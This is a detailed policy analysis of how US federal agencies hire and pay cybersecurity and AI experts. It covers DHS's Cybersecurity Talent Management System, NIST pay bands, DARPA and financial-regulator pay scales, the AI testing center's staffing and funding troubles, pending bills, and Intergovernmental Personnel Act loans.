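A General Schedule job has a grade before anyone fills it, but under the Cybersecurity Talent Management System (CTMS), DHS creates a "qualified position" when it appoints someone. The position combines that person's assessed skills with the range of cybersecurity work they can do. It stays with them when they change assignments and ends when they leave. Personnel specialists call this "rank in person", and the armed forces use a similar system. A malware analyst who learns cloud security can take on new work at a higher salary without competing for another job.

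DHS has only partly moved away from grades, since it still sorts employees into 11 career levels, each with a typical salary range and amount of experience. A bigger change is that technical experts can earn as much as managers. In DHS's *Career Level Guide* (2025), the typical starting salary for the most senior technical specialists goes up to $212,500, compared with $201,500 for senior managers.

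The next table shows the levels open to someone who stays in technical work. The last column includes the 10 percent supplement that DHS adds in the Washington area.

| Career level | Years of experience | Typical starting salary, 2025 | In Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity specialist | 0–2 | $67,200–$87,000 | $73,920–$95,700 |
| Associate specialist | 3+ | $82,000–$107,000 | $90,200–$117,700 |
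| Senior specialist | 5+ | $105,600–$134,000 | $116,160–$147,400 |
| Staff specialist | 8+ | $128,400–$161,500 | $141,240–$177,650 |
| Principal specialist | 12+ | $153,100–$194,500 | $168,410–$213,950 |
| Senior principal specialist | 15+ | $168,900–$212,500 | $185,790–$233,750 |

The supplement is much smaller than General Schedule locality pay because the salary ranges already reflect average cybersecurity pay across the country.

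### One applicant, from test to offer

Suppose a security engineer with nine years of experience applies for a technical job in Washington. She uploads a résumé and answers questions about her experience and the work she wants. She does not need a degree.

She then faces three rounds of assessment, which take about five to six hours in total, according to DHS's *Assessment Guide*. She has to pass each round to reach the next. The first is online and includes a job simulation and a 30-minute questionnaire about her working style. In 2022 DHS described the other rounds as tests at an assessment center, some simulating work situations, and an interview built around realistic scenarios. Unlike applicants for many other federal jobs until recently, she never rates her own proficiency.

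DHS can also accept proof of skill such as a patent, peer-reviewed cybersecurity research or a prize in a federal cybersecurity competition. Accepting research would suit a researcher whose best evidence of ability is published work.

If she passes, she can join a talent pool, where DHS offices can consider her for up to a year. An office that selects her assigns her a career level, and her nine years of experience fit that of staff specialist. DHS then sets her salary based on her assessed skills, career level and expected contribution, and on its own hiring priorities. It can ignore her previous salary. Suppose it offers her $160,000, near the middle of the Washington range.

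For comparison, *Information Technology Cybersecurity Specialist* (2026), from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), another part of DHS, advertised an ordinary General Schedule job in Fairfax, Virginia, just outside Washington, at $121,785 to $187,093. That range runs from GS-13, step 1, to GS-14, step 10. The engineer's $160,000 is 31 percent more than the starting salary at GS-13 but only 11 percent more than the starting salary at GS-14, about $143,900. An agency could match her offer by citing superior qualifications and starting her at GS-14, step 5, on about $163,100. The CTMS figures are for 2025 and the General Schedule figures for 2026, but the 1 percent raise between those years barely affects the comparison.

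With bonuses, a GS-14 at step 1 can earn more than the CTMS recruit over two years. DHS can offer her a signing bonus of up to 20 percent of salary, or $32,000. A second payment of 20 percent the next year would bring her two-year total to $384,000. The GS-14 would get about $431,700 with the maximum recruitment incentive for two years of service. Few agencies could afford to offer that routinely, and the incentive ends after two years, whereas the CTMS recruit's higher salary continues and counts toward her pension. But OPM has made ordinary recruitment incentives more generous since DHS designed its system, so CTMS offers less of an advantage than it did in 2021.

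The pay advantage is clearer at the bottom and top of the scale. A graduate with a master's degree normally starts at GS-9 on about $70,600 in Washington, while an entry-level CTMS recruit typically starts on up to $95,700. For the most senior specialists, the top of the typical range in Washington is 19 percent above the General Schedule cap of $197,200.

### Salaries above the usual cap

The regulation sets five salary limits, ranging from base pay for GS-15, step 10 ($164,301 in 2026) to the vice president's pay ($255,800 when DHS published the rule). DHS assigns one of these limits to each salary range, and the local supplement cannot raise an employee's salary above it. A senior principal specialist in Washington may therefore receive less than the $233,750 in the table.

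The secretary or a delegate can approve a higher salary for a specific exceptional person, up to 150 percent of the rate for level I of the Executive Schedule, or $379,650 in 2026. That is more than the $350,000 Anthropic advertised for a senior research engineer but less than half of the $850,000 at the top of its range for another research job. The recruit has to accept a renewable appointment of up to three years. DHS reserves salaries above its published ranges for widely recognized experts and industry leaders, according to its *Career Tracks*.

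Another limit applies to salary and bonuses combined. When a General Schedule employee's pay exceeds the yearly limit, the agency pays the excess later, but a CTMS employee forfeits it.

### Raises without steps

At least once a year, DHS considers whether to give each employee a "recognition adjustment", a permanent raise for new skills or for the effect of their work on the department's cybersecurity. It uses a review of the employee's achievements to decide. DHS separately reviews training and basic performance, which it grades pass or fail. Bonuses can reach 20 percent of salary, or 50 percent with the approval of the secretary or a delegate.

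This lets DHS reward a strong engineer after one year without waiting for a step increase or a promotion, but she has no guaranteed raise. If DHS left her salary at $160,000, a GS-14 colleague who started at step 1 would earn about $158,300 after three years and $163,100 after five, even if Congress and the president froze the pay table. DHS can raise its salary ranges when market pay rises, but that guarantees a raise only to people at the bottom of a range.

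An employee who responds to cyberattacks may also miss out on overtime pay, because CTMS has no overtime pay or compensatory time off. DHS can, however, make special payments for unusual working conditions.

### Fewer recruits than DHS expected

By 2024 DHS had made 345 job offers through CTMS, and 189 of them (55 percent) had led to someone starting work, according to Nextgov/FCW's *ICE — overwhelmed with applicants — leans on cyber talent program* (2025). The other 156 people may have declined, failed a background check or still been waiting for one. Those hired worked at CISA, the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the office of the department's chief information officer. An older audit reported by HSToday counted about 14,000 DHS employees who did some cybersecurity work, so CTMS recruits made up little more than 1 percent of that workforce.

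The department's inspector general returned to the subject in a review of DHS's main management problems. DHS includes the inspector general's report on such problems in its *Fiscal Year 2025 Agency Financial Report* (2026). According to FEDagent's *DHS Hiring Practices Undermine Law Enforcement Staffing Surge*, the review found that DHS had hired only several hundred people through CTMS since 2021, compared with an estimate of 2,000.

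Job cuts explain some of the later shortfall. CTMS recruits were especially vulnerable to the dismissals of early 2025 because their probation lasts three years, and almost everyone hired since the launch was still on probation. But the total of 189 employees dates from before the cuts, so most of the gap must have other causes.

### Why hiring fell short

The inspector general attributed DHS's trouble hiring cybersecurity, IT and AI staff to inconsistent hiring practices across the department, higher private-sector pay and complex clearance requirements. These problems affect every route into the department. Higher private-sector pay is the least convincing explanation for the failure of CTMS, since the system can pay more than the General Schedule.

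The evidence that clearances delay hiring is stronger. In September 2026, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said that roughly 250 prospective hires were waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). That is more people than CTMS had placed in the whole department by 2024, although some of the 250 may have applied through other routes. Better tests and higher salaries do not shorten this wait.

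The tests probably add to the delay. Five or six hours of testing is reasonable to ask of a serious candidate, but the three rounds have separate invitations and appointments. They can be spread over a far longer period, and a company may have made the candidate an offer by the end of it.

DHS offices can also avoid CTMS. Each part of the department runs its own recruitment and can fill many technical jobs through direct hire, using familiar grades and salary tables. A manager with one vacancy has little reason to learn a new system of levels, assessments and pay reviews. ICE advertised its ordinary cybersecurity job in March 2026, four months after its technology chief publicly praised CTMS, and the announcement was open for only six days.

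Existing employees also have good reasons to hesitate, because they must compete for a place, start a new three-year probation whatever their previous service, and give up any retention incentive. A GS-14 employee at step 1 in Washington with a 25 percent incentive receives about $179,900, slightly more than the top of the typical range for a staff specialist. That employee would probably need a place at the principal level to avoid a pay cut, and DHS typically looks for at least 12 years of experience at that level.

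### ICE and the quality of recruits

ICE turned to the system in November 2025, while expanding rapidly to carry out President Trump's deportation policy. Its acting chief information officer, Dustin Goetz, said his office wanted to "exploit" CTMS further. He told an industry conference that anyone who passed the exam was well qualified and that the system "definitely pays them what they're worth". According to MeriTalk, he called the exam "a very, very technical test".

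Goetz's office had received about 60,000 applications that year. It used AI to sort the résumés in three or four days, and staff checked the results. He estimated that this saved at least two years of work. A skills test is a useful second filter for an office with that many applicants, because résumés are easy to polish and many applicants will look alike on paper. The interviews are harder to expand because each one needs staff time.

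His praise is the best available evidence on the quality of CTMS recruits, but it comes from a manager who was promoting the system. A stronger test would compare the later performance of CTMS recruits with that of cybersecurity staff brought in through direct hire. The regulation already provides for a board of officials to periodically evaluate whether the system is recruiting and retaining the right people, and the board may bring in an independent evaluator.

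GAO found in January 2025 that DHS fully followed 14 of 15 recommended practices for planning its cybersecurity workforce, more than any of the other four departments it examined. The exception was evaluating and revising the plan. DHS first delayed the evaluation to update its strategy for the new administration, then promised a study, by the end of 2025, of what had worked. Retention figures would be especially useful because DHS argued in 2022 that market-based salaries would reduce the need for retention bonuses. Comparing departures could show whether it was right.

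### AI specialists and the AI Corps

CTMS covers only cybersecurity work. An engineer who tests whether an AI model can break into computer networks, or who protects a model from theft, would plausibly qualify. A specialist who builds a chatbot for disaster victims probably would not. The published hiring totals do not separate AI specialists from other recruits, so it is unclear whether DHS has hired any through CTMS.

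The department instead used direct hire for the AI Corps, its main AI recruitment drive. It began recruiting in February 2024, and the first ten of the 50 planned experts had joined by June, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DHS hires initial cohort of 10 to join its AI Corps* (2024). FedScoop reported that the total later reached 31.

More than 14,000 people applied to the AI Corps, many from large technology companies such as Meta and Google, according to FedScoop's *Secret Service begins recruiting for AI working group*. The corps had 50 positions at its height, or about 280 applications for each. Ordinary federal salaries evidently did not stop these people from applying, although some of the best engineers may never have considered it.

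The AI Corps also made applicants a clearer offer than CTMS did. They knew they would join one team with a director and a list of projects, whereas CTMS recruits for many offices that may not have a suitable opening. The Corps helped build a generative AI tool for the whole department. The Maryland governor's office, which later hired Corps director Michael Boyce as a senior AI adviser, described the Corps as a group of 50 senior experts whose work reached 22 offices.

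By March 2026, FedScoop was citing reports that the DHS AI Corps had disbanded and that the department had reassigned its remaining members. DHS did not respond to questions about the team. The department had lost more than 800 IT managers in 14 months, so the AI Corps was part of a much wider loss of technical staff.

The Secret Service, another DHS agency, was by then recruiting a ten-person AI team on the same model. Its chief information officer, Chris Kraft, had worked on the AI Corps at headquarters. He argued that a team inside an agency would be closer to the agency's work than a central group would be.

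## Senior technical pay bands and agencies with their own scales

The Homeland Security system covers only one kind of work in that department. Congress has exempted four other groups from General Schedule pay: senior scientists across government, NIST, the Pentagon's research agency, and the regulators of banks and markets. CAISI, the government's AI testing center, pays its staff under NIST's exemption, which has the lowest pay ceiling of the four.

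| Arrangement | Usual salary ceiling, 2026 | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Senior-level (SL) and scientific or professional (ST) posts | $228,000 | $209,600 where the agency has no certified appraisal system |
| NIST pay bands | $197,200 | None within the bands |
| Science and engineering appointments at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) | $228,000 | $379,650 for up to five posts |
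| Financial regulators' own scales | No dollar figure in law | Each regulator sets its own maximum |

### Senior experts who do not manage

Most civil servants who want to rise above GS-15 have to become managers. SL and ST posts are for people who do more demanding work than a GS-15 but do not run an organization. ST posts cover high-level research and development, and SL posts cover other expert work. Congress created the first scientific posts in 1947, when ordinary pay was making it hard for military laboratories to keep leading researchers.

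Salaries for both start at $151,661, according to OPM. An agency with a certified appraisal system can pay these staff up to $292,300 a year in salary and bonuses combined, compared with $253,100 for General Schedule employees.

SL and ST staff receive no locality pay, so in San Francisco a scientist on the minimum salary would earn less than a GS-14 at step 1, who receives $157,236. The posts help only if the agency pays near the top of the range. The maximum is only 16 percent above the General Schedule cap, and Anthropic advertised a senior research engineer job at $350,000, which is 54 percent more than that maximum.

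CAISSI could plausibly justify ST posts for its leading researchers, since inventing ways to test AI models is research. But OPM limits how many posts each agency has, and the work must be above GS-15 level, so they are a poor fit for a brilliant engineer three years out of university. There is little evidence on whether the higher pay ceiling improves recruitment. A 2008 law raised it because many salaries had bunched near the old ceiling, but that alone doesn't show that scientists were leaving.

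### NIST's pay bands

NIST began testing pay bands in 1988 to help it compete for scientists, and Congress later made the system permanent. Scientists and engineers have five bands. The next table shows the salaries for Washington (NIST, 2026) and San Francisco (NIST, 2026).

| Band | Equivalent grades | Washington | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| III | GS-11 and GS-12 | $85,447–$133,142 | $93,358–$145,468 |
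| IV | GS-13 and GS-14 | $121,785–$187,093 | $133,060–$197,200 |
| V | GS-15 | $169,279–$197,200 | $184,950–$197,200 |

NIST can pay mid-career engineers more than an ordinary agency can because its pay band IV covers both GS-13 and GS-14. In Washington, an engineer with enough experience for GS-13 but not GS-14 could earn at most $158,322 at an ordinary agency, the top step of GS-13. NIST can hire her into band IV and pay her up to $187,093 a year, or $28,771 more. It can also raise her salary for good performance without promoting her.

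The advantage disappears near the top because NIST's bands stop at the General Schedule cap. In San Francisco, band V spans only $12,250. Until Congress or the president raises the cap, a senior engineer hired at the bottom of that band can get raises totaling at most 6.6 percent, no matter how long or how well they work. Bands IV and V also have the same maximum there, so a promotion from IV to V may bring no raise.

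Evaluations of the original experiment reported more competitive starting salaries and better retention of strong performers. The results are encouraging evidence that the bands can reward good scientists, but they date from before NIST had to compete with AI companies.

### DARPA's scientists

DARPA funds high-risk research for the armed forces. Its program managers typically come from universities or industry, run research projects for a few years and then leave. Congress decided that ordinary hiring was too slow and the pay too low for people who would stay so briefly, so in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 1999 it let the agency appoint scientists and engineers outside the usual civil service procedures.

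The authority is now permanent, in section 1599h of title 10 of the US Code. Appointments can last four years and be extended by up to two more. Most recruits can earn up to the maximum for SL posts. DARPA can pay up to 150 percent of the rate for level I of the Executive Schedule, or $379,650, for as many as five positions chosen by its director. The DHS cybersecurity system has the same limit for exceptional recruits.

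Congress extended the program several times before making it permanent, so lawmakers evidently thought it worked, but a comparison of recruits would be stronger evidence. Retention figures would not settle whether the program worked either, because DARPA wants its program managers to leave after a few years. Apart from salary, the job also appeals because program managers can direct millions of dollars to research ideas they believe in.

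### Financial regulators

Congress freed the main banking regulators from General Schedule pay in 1989, after the savings and loan crisis, so they could compete for examiners with the banks they supervised. It left out the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which lost lawyers and accountants to both Wall Street and the better-paid banking agencies. GAO reported that about a third of the SEC's staff left between 1998 and 2000. Congress gave the SEC its own pay scale in 2002.

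The law requires these regulators to keep their pay roughly comparable, which discourages them from poaching each other's staff. It sets no dollar ceiling, and the SEC's top salaries exceed the General Schedule cap. A machine-learning specialist who examines trading algorithms for the SEC can therefore earn more than one who tests the most advanced AI models for NIST.

Turnover at the SEC fell after its pay exemption, but it is hard to say how much of the drop came from pay, since the collapse of technology shares had also made private employers less eager to hire. The exemption still seems justified, because the commission was losing people to other government agencies that paid more for similar work.

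The same argument would apply to CAISSI, whose staff test the products of companies that could hire them. Unlike CAISSI, however, banking regulators charge the institutions they supervise, so they can fund higher salaries without an appropriation from Congress.

### What CAISSI offered

CAISSI advertised several technical jobs in the winter of 2025–26, when it was still called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Apply on USAJobs*, NIST's December notice of a research scientist vacancy, listed a range of $120,579 to $195,200 for bands IV and V. NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026) listed $121,785 to $197,200 for a similar job open from February 3 to 23. Those figures come from a job board's copy of the USAJOBS listing, but they exactly match the bottom of band IV in Washington and the federal cap in NIST's pay tables.

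The February recruit would assess American and foreign AI systems, build the testing software and brief officials on the results. NIST justified using direct hire by citing a severe shortage of candidates, whereas OPM had based its governmentwide AI authority on a critical need. NIST could extend the appointment for up to four years without another competition.

The requirements were high for the pay. NIST said band V applicants for the center's agent security team could qualify with advanced expertise in attacking and defending machine-learning systems. For a job testing biological AI models, which paid at most $197,200, NIST wanted band V candidates with a record of exceptional research leadership, and gave "having authored a widely-used benchmark or model" as an example of the skill it sought.

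All of these were IT specialist jobs, including the biological one. Applicants had to show relevant experience, paid or unpaid, and could not qualify through education alone. Their résumés could not exceed two pages. The application included four optional, unscored essay questions, and applicants had to certify that they had not used a language model to answer them.

### What the package solved

Together, direct hire and pay bands let a manager who finds an unusual candidate make an offer quickly and set the salary well above the entry rate for the equivalent grade. The San Francisco office also makes it easier for engineers who live near the AI companies to take a job, although the center expects most staff to work in person.

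The package had some success. In March 2026, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with President Trump, published a review of federal AI staffing, *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, by Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood. According to the review, most of the center's staff were computer scientists, engineers and machine-learning experts who had worked at leading AI companies, research universities or startups, so the federal cap had not kept all such experts away. The institute, which was arguing for a larger center, had reason to praise the staff but also to stress how hard they were to hire.

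Other terms made the jobs less attractive. According to the advertisements, recruits might have to serve a one-year trial period, after which NIST would dismiss them unless it certified in writing that keeping them advanced the public interest. An engineer might therefore give up unvested shares for a job that could end after a year just because NIST had not completed the certification.

Salvador and colleagues argued that industry experts also hesitate to join the government because they would have to sell most of their shares in technology companies. CAISI recruits must disclose their finances within 30 days of starting and every year afterwards. The Tech Force lets company nominees keep their shares, but this arrangement would hardly suit someone who evaluates AI models.

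CAISSI also employs only US citizens, and the think tank's brief describes the staff of AI developers as mostly foreign nationals. If that is right, the rule excludes more than half of the people with the most relevant experience. There may be good security reasons for the rule, since the center works with classified information and companies' unreleased models. But it makes the shortage of candidates worse, and a higher pay cap would not fix that.

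### A small center stops hiring

In March the center had only 20 to 30 full-time employees. Salvador and colleagues took that figure from a Harvard internship listing, so it is approximate. The White House's AI Action Plan had given the center seventeen tasks, or fewer than two people per task. The tasks range from testing models for dangerous biological knowledge to helping write international standards.

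By September 30, NIST's *Careers at CAISI* listed all six of the center's teams as not currently hiring. The only remaining route was a research associateship run by the National Academies, through which the Applied Systems team accepted applications twice a year. Nine months earlier, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* had listed "multiple ways to get involved", including federal jobs, guest researcher posts and work with nonprofits.

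The center was also losing its leaders. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026). His replacement resigned after a few months. In November the head of NIST was serving as the center's acting director.

In October the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. Reuters relayed the report in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) but could not immediately reach the White House or the Commerce Department. The officials would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department, although six months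 earlier the commerce secretary had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center.

Two former officials later told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. This broadly supports The Information's story but does not confirm that the three officials had moved. Losing three people would be serious for a center this small, especially if they led teams. Some people told the AP, though, that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

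### What pay can explain

Pay probably limits whom CAISI can attract. Kratsios told a House hearing in July that the experts needed for testing were especially hard to recruit because they could easily earn more in the private sector, FedScoop reported. The advertised salaries support his claim, since a candidate for the center's most senior technical jobs could earn at least 77 percent more in the Anthropic job, excluding any shares. Pay could also explain some of the departures, but nobody has published the center's turnover or the number of candidates who rejected its offers.

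Pay cannot explain why every team stopped hiring. The salary range was the same in September as in February, when the center was recruiting. An office that has trouble competing on salary normally leaves its vacancies open. The freeze also covered the Partnerships team. That team manages agreements and helps develop guidelines, so it presumably needs fewer of the engineers AI companies want most.

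A shortage of money is a more likely cause. The center receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to ABC News. If 25 employees each earned the maximum salary, their pay would total $4.9 million, before benefits, computing power or outside experts. Paying each of them $350,000 would cost $8.75 million and leave little for testing models.

Uncertainty about who ran the center could also have stopped recruitment. An acting director may not want to fill posts that a successor or the White House might reorganize, and candidates may hesitate to join without knowing whom they will work for. Some teams may also have filled their vacancies. The careers page lists no reason, but the reported departures make a full staff seem unlikely.

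CAISSI had also stopped publishing its research, and by August members of Congress were asking why. This could hurt recruitment in a way that salary tables do not show. The December vacancy had included writing research papers for publication as part of the job. Scientists who might accept lower pay to do visible work in the public interest are less likely to do so if nobody outside government can read their reports.

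### Bills to raise the center's pay

Several proposals in Congress would let the center pay some experts more. The most advanced is H.R. 9363, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in June with sponsors from both parties. The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), as drafted on June 16, would let the commerce secretary appoint up to 15 scientists, engineers and other professionals without following the usual laws on hiring, job classification and pay. Their salaries could reach the vice president's official rate, $292,300 in 2026.

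That would reduce the gap with the $350,000 job from 77 percent to 20 percent, not counting shares. Fifteen appointments would be a lot for a center with 20 to 30 staff. Raising all 15 salaries from the federal cap to the new maximum would cost about $1.4 million a year, which is 14 percent of the current budget but 7 percent of the $20 million a year that the draft would authorize.

Under the draft, the center's director would also join White House discussions on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. That might solve some of the coordination problems without moving staff out of NIST. But the section would expire five years after becoming law, so the draft offers experts less security than a permanent pay scale would.

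The House science committee approved the bill in June after replacing its text with an amended version, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills*. Obernolte called the proposed funding "insufficient" and offered an amendment to authorize $100 million a year, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the center needed, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He also withdrew an amendment to remove the limit on technical experts. House Science Committee Republicans said the amendment was meant to let the center hire enough experts to do its job.

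A Senate bill, S. 3952, includes a section on expanding the authority to hire "critical technical experts", according to the text published by U.S. Congress. The bill would raise the number of these appointments at NIST from 15 to 30 and extend the authority to the end of 2035, according to PolicyRisk, a website that summarizes legislation. NIST therefore appears to have this authority already, but the center's winter advertisements used the ordinary pay bands. Before doubling the limit, Congress could usefully ask how many of the 15 existing places NIST has filled and whether any went to AI evaluators.

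The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft, contains the most generous funding. It would authorize $100 million a year for the center from 2027 to 2029 and let it pay critical technical experts more than the General Schedule allows, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office. The center could also charge fees to large AI developers and to the organizations it licensed to audit them. Banking regulators fund their higher salaries in a similar way. Fees could give the center a steadier income, but if it depended on AI companies for them, it would need safeguards for its independence.

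The same draft would let the Labor Department appoint up to 20 AI experts in the excepted service at GS-15 pay. They would be easier to hire but would still earn no more than the federal cap.

Salvador and colleagues proposed broadening special hiring by letting agency heads or their chief AI officers each appoint up to 20 "Highly Qualified AI Experts", with the freedom over hiring and pay that the Pentagon already has for a limited number of specialists. The think tank also wanted $50 million to $100 million a year for the center and preferential access to Tech Force recruits. The larger budget matters most, because an office that has stopped hiring cannot use a new pay authority.

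H.R. 9363 and S. 3952 will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass them first. The next Congress could reintroduce them. Until one becomes law and Congress funds it, the center's main offer to a senior engineer remains a band V salary of at most $197,200.

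## Borrowed staff and fixed-term appointments

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies borrow people from universities and other public or nonprofit employers for up to four years. Experts on these loans, known as IPA assignments, can stay on their home employer's payroll, where the federal pay cap does not apply. A university professor on loan to CAISSI could therefore keep a salary of $260,000, which is $62,800 more than the center can pay its own engineers.

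### Who can lend staff

Universities, federally funded research centers, and state, local and tribal governments can lend staff, according to OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act*. The law also covers certain "other organizations". GAO's *National Science Foundation* (2018) lists these as associations of state or local governments and their officials, and nonprofits that provide advice, research or training to governments or universities as one of their main functions. A nonprofit that evaluates AI models might qualify. The borrowing agency would check its articles of incorporation, bylaws and tax status. Once one agency certifies an organization, others can accept the certification.

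Companies fit none of these categories. Congress wrote the law to help the federal government cooperate with other governments and with universities, and an agency head must find that the work will benefit both sides. Excluding companies also prevents an engineer from testing AI models for the government while earning a salary from a company that makes them.

An engineer who leaves a company for a university becomes eligible after 90 days in a career position there. Students who work as research assistants are not eligible, which rules out many doctoral students with recent experience with AI experiments.

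### From agreement to return

Suppose CAISI wants to borrow a computer science professor to design tests of AI agents. The center, the professor, and her university must all agree to the loan. The center does not need OPM's approval and does not have to run a competition.

The center and the university then sign a written agreement covering her duties, the goals of the assignment, her salary and travel costs, and how the two employers will split those costs. It should also guarantee that she can return to her old job or one with comparable pay, duties and seniority.

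The U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* limits the first assignment to two years and lets the agency extend it by up to two more. After four continuous years, she must return to the university for at least 12 months before another assignment. She can work part-time for the center, so she could keep supervising her laboratory.

Either employer can end the loan at any time, preferably with 30 days' notice. It ends immediately if the borrowed employee loses her university job. The program is a poor way to build a permanent team, because OPM tells agencies not to offer borrowed staff permanent posts. OPM's reason is that the program is not meant to help people change careers.

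### How a borrowed expert can earn more than the cap

An agency can borrow a university expert by appointment or by detail. An appointee becomes a temporary federal employee on a federal salary, subject to the usual cap, while someone on detail remains a university employee. The U.S. Code sets a minimum for pay while on detail, but no maximum. If the expert's university salary is below the federal rate for the job, the agency makes up the difference, and if it is above that rate, the expert keeps the higher salary. The agency may reimburse the university for all, some or none of the cost.

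The next table shows the cost for one year if the professor earns $260,000, her benefits cost another 35 percent, and the university pays a tenth of the total.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| University salary | $260,000 |
| Benefits | $91,000 |
| Total cost | $351,000 |
| University's share (10%) | $35,100 |
| Agency's share (90%) | $315,900 |

The professor earns 32 percent more than the best-paid General Schedule employee. A federal employee at the cap would cost the agency about $264,200 if benefits added 34 percent to salary, as they did at the National Science Foundation (NSF) in fiscal year 2024. The loan costs the agency about $51,700 (20 percent) more, before travel and housing. The university would have to pay about 25 percent of the total for the agency's costs to be equal.

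OPM advises the employer that benefits more to pay the larger share. A university can reasonably argue that it is losing a teacher for two years, while an agency can point out that she will return with useful knowledge and contacts. The $315,900 would be about 3 percent of CAISI's annual budget. The center would still pay less than the $350,000 salary in the Anthropic advertisement, and the professor would keep her tenure.

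### What borrowing cost the National Science Foundation

The National Science Foundation is the best-documented user of Intergovernmental Personnel Act assignments. It calls its borrowed scientists "rotators". Most help decide which research proposals to fund, and some have led divisions.

| Date | Rotators on IPA assignments |
|---|---|
| 2004 | 126 |
| 2012 | 190 |
| 2017 | 162 |
| 2020 | 201 |
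| October 2024 | about 300, including a few other non-federal staff |
| Plan for fiscal year 2027 | 150 |

The NSF Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Cost Associated with NSF's Use of Intergovernmental Personnel Act Assignees* (2013) found that 184 rotators cost about $6.7 million a year more than permanent employees would have, or over $36,000 each, according to the office's later testimony (2021). Uncapped salaries were one reason. NSF also paid for more expensive university benefits, living allowances, and trips home to continue research, and it compensated rotators for lost consulting income.

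NSF responded by cutting these extras. From fiscal year 2017 it limited research trips and stopped replacing lost consulting income, which had cost up to $10,000 a year per person. It also began requiring universities to pay 10 percent of salary and benefits unless it granted a waiver. Before that, NSF asked for 15 percent but left the decision to the universities, and only half of assignments included any contribution. By 2020, 90 percent of assignments included one.

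*Rotator Study* (Freyman, 2022), NSF's own evaluation, found that the changes made rotators cheaper than comparable federal employees from fiscal year 2019. But part of the improvement came from rising federal staff costs, and the comparison includes only salary and benefits. GAO figures suggest that other costs, such as living allowances and research trips, made up about 12 percent of spending on rotators between 2008 and 2017. Some of those costs have since disappeared, but the rest could still cancel out a small saving.

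The average also does not show how much NSF paid for scarce skills. In 2017, 63 of the 162 rotators earned more than $187,000, then the maximum for senior federal executives. Their salaries averaged about $224,000 and reached about $311,000. More than half of the 63 worked in the computing or engineering directorates, and NSF explained that federal pay was often uncompetitive in those fields.

NSF also had an alternative with capped pay, its Visiting Scientist, Engineer, and Educator program, which puts academics on the federal payroll while they take unpaid leave from their universities. The program had 40 people in 2017, a quarter of the number on IPA assignments. The pay cap may help explain the difference, but visiting appointments are also shorter, usually a year with a possible second.

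### Conflicts of interest and borrowed managers

A person on an IPA assignment must obey most of the same conflict-of-interest laws as a federal employee. They cannot take part in a matter in which they, their immediate family or their home employer has a financial interest. A rotator from the University of Michigan therefore cannot decide on a grant to Michigan. A similar problem could arise at CAISSI if the center asked the professor to test a model from an AI company that funds her university laboratory.

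Borrowed staff face another conflict of interest if they manage federal employees. GAO's *Personnel Mobility Program*, a January 2022 review of several agencies, led OPM to clarify in July 2022 that borrowed staff could lead projects but could not rate, reward or discipline employees. OPM had warned that such duties would create "a significant conflict of interest issue for all parties involved."

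NSF was slow to comply. In October 2024 rotators held 27 supervisory posts, including half of the division director jobs and six of the eight jobs for assistant directors, who lead its directorates, according to the NSF Office of Inspector General's *Review of NSF's Use of Non-Federal Employees in Supervisory Positions* (2025). They directly supervised 197 people, and another 827, or 41 percent of the workforce, were further down their chains of command. Even after OPM confirmed in September 2024 that rotators were not allowed to hold supervisory posts, NSF advertised two more that were open to them.

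NSF agreed with the findings. It had explained that nearly every part of the agency would have to change and that it had a fixed number of executive posts for permanent staff. Those difficulties were real, but NSF had known about the guidance for more than two years. It had also accepted all five recommendations in an earlier review of how it vets borrowed staff, the NSF Office of Inspector General's *Audit of NSF's Vetting Process* (2023).

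Conflicts can also arise after someone leaves. Mervis's *New Inspector General Finds NSF Resistant to Oversight* describes an old case involving a University of Maryland sociologist who had been an NSF program director. NSF broke its own rule that former employees must wait at least a year before discussing a possible grant with its officials. A returning AI evaluator could also be tempted to discuss grants too soon, because the people best placed to fund more testing research may be former colleagues.

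### Fewer rotators, with AI as a priority

In May 2025 the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced that it would cut its temporary workforce from 368 people to about 70, according to its *Workforce Restructuring Actions* (2025). The 368 included rotators, visiting scientists and federal employees on time-limited appointments. NSF planned to let their appointments expire, except for key leaders and people who supported the president's priorities in AI, biotechnology, nuclear energy, quantum science and translational science, which turns research into practical uses.

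The National Science Foundation's 2026 budget request, in *Organizational Excellence*, included 70 rotators. Its 2027 request raised the number to 150, still about half the 287 in its 2025 plan. The 2027 request again lists AI first among the fields rotators would support, but gives no separate number for AI.

These are the clearest documented uses of IPA assignments for AI work, but they mostly concern research funding. An expert who can judge a proposal for a new training method may have no experience of testing a finished model for dangerous abilities. CAISI has had other ways to use outside experts, such as guest researcher posts.

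Career employees now hold all seven filled posts at the head of NSF's directorates, and no borrowed staff supervise federal employees, according to Zhang (2026) in *NSF Elevates Career Staff to Lead Directorates*. The remaining assistant directors, at least some of them rotators, still provide scientific leadership. This division of work seems sensible because a professor can set a project's technical direction without deciding a civil servant's annual rating.

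### Other temporary routes

A term appointment makes someone an ordinary federal employee until a fixed end date. An agency can use one when it does not need the position permanently, and can combine it with direct hire, as CAISSI did in its winter advertisements. The recruit gets the usual federal salary and most benefits, but the pay cap applies in full. Unlike a professor on loan, a term employee generally has no job to return to.

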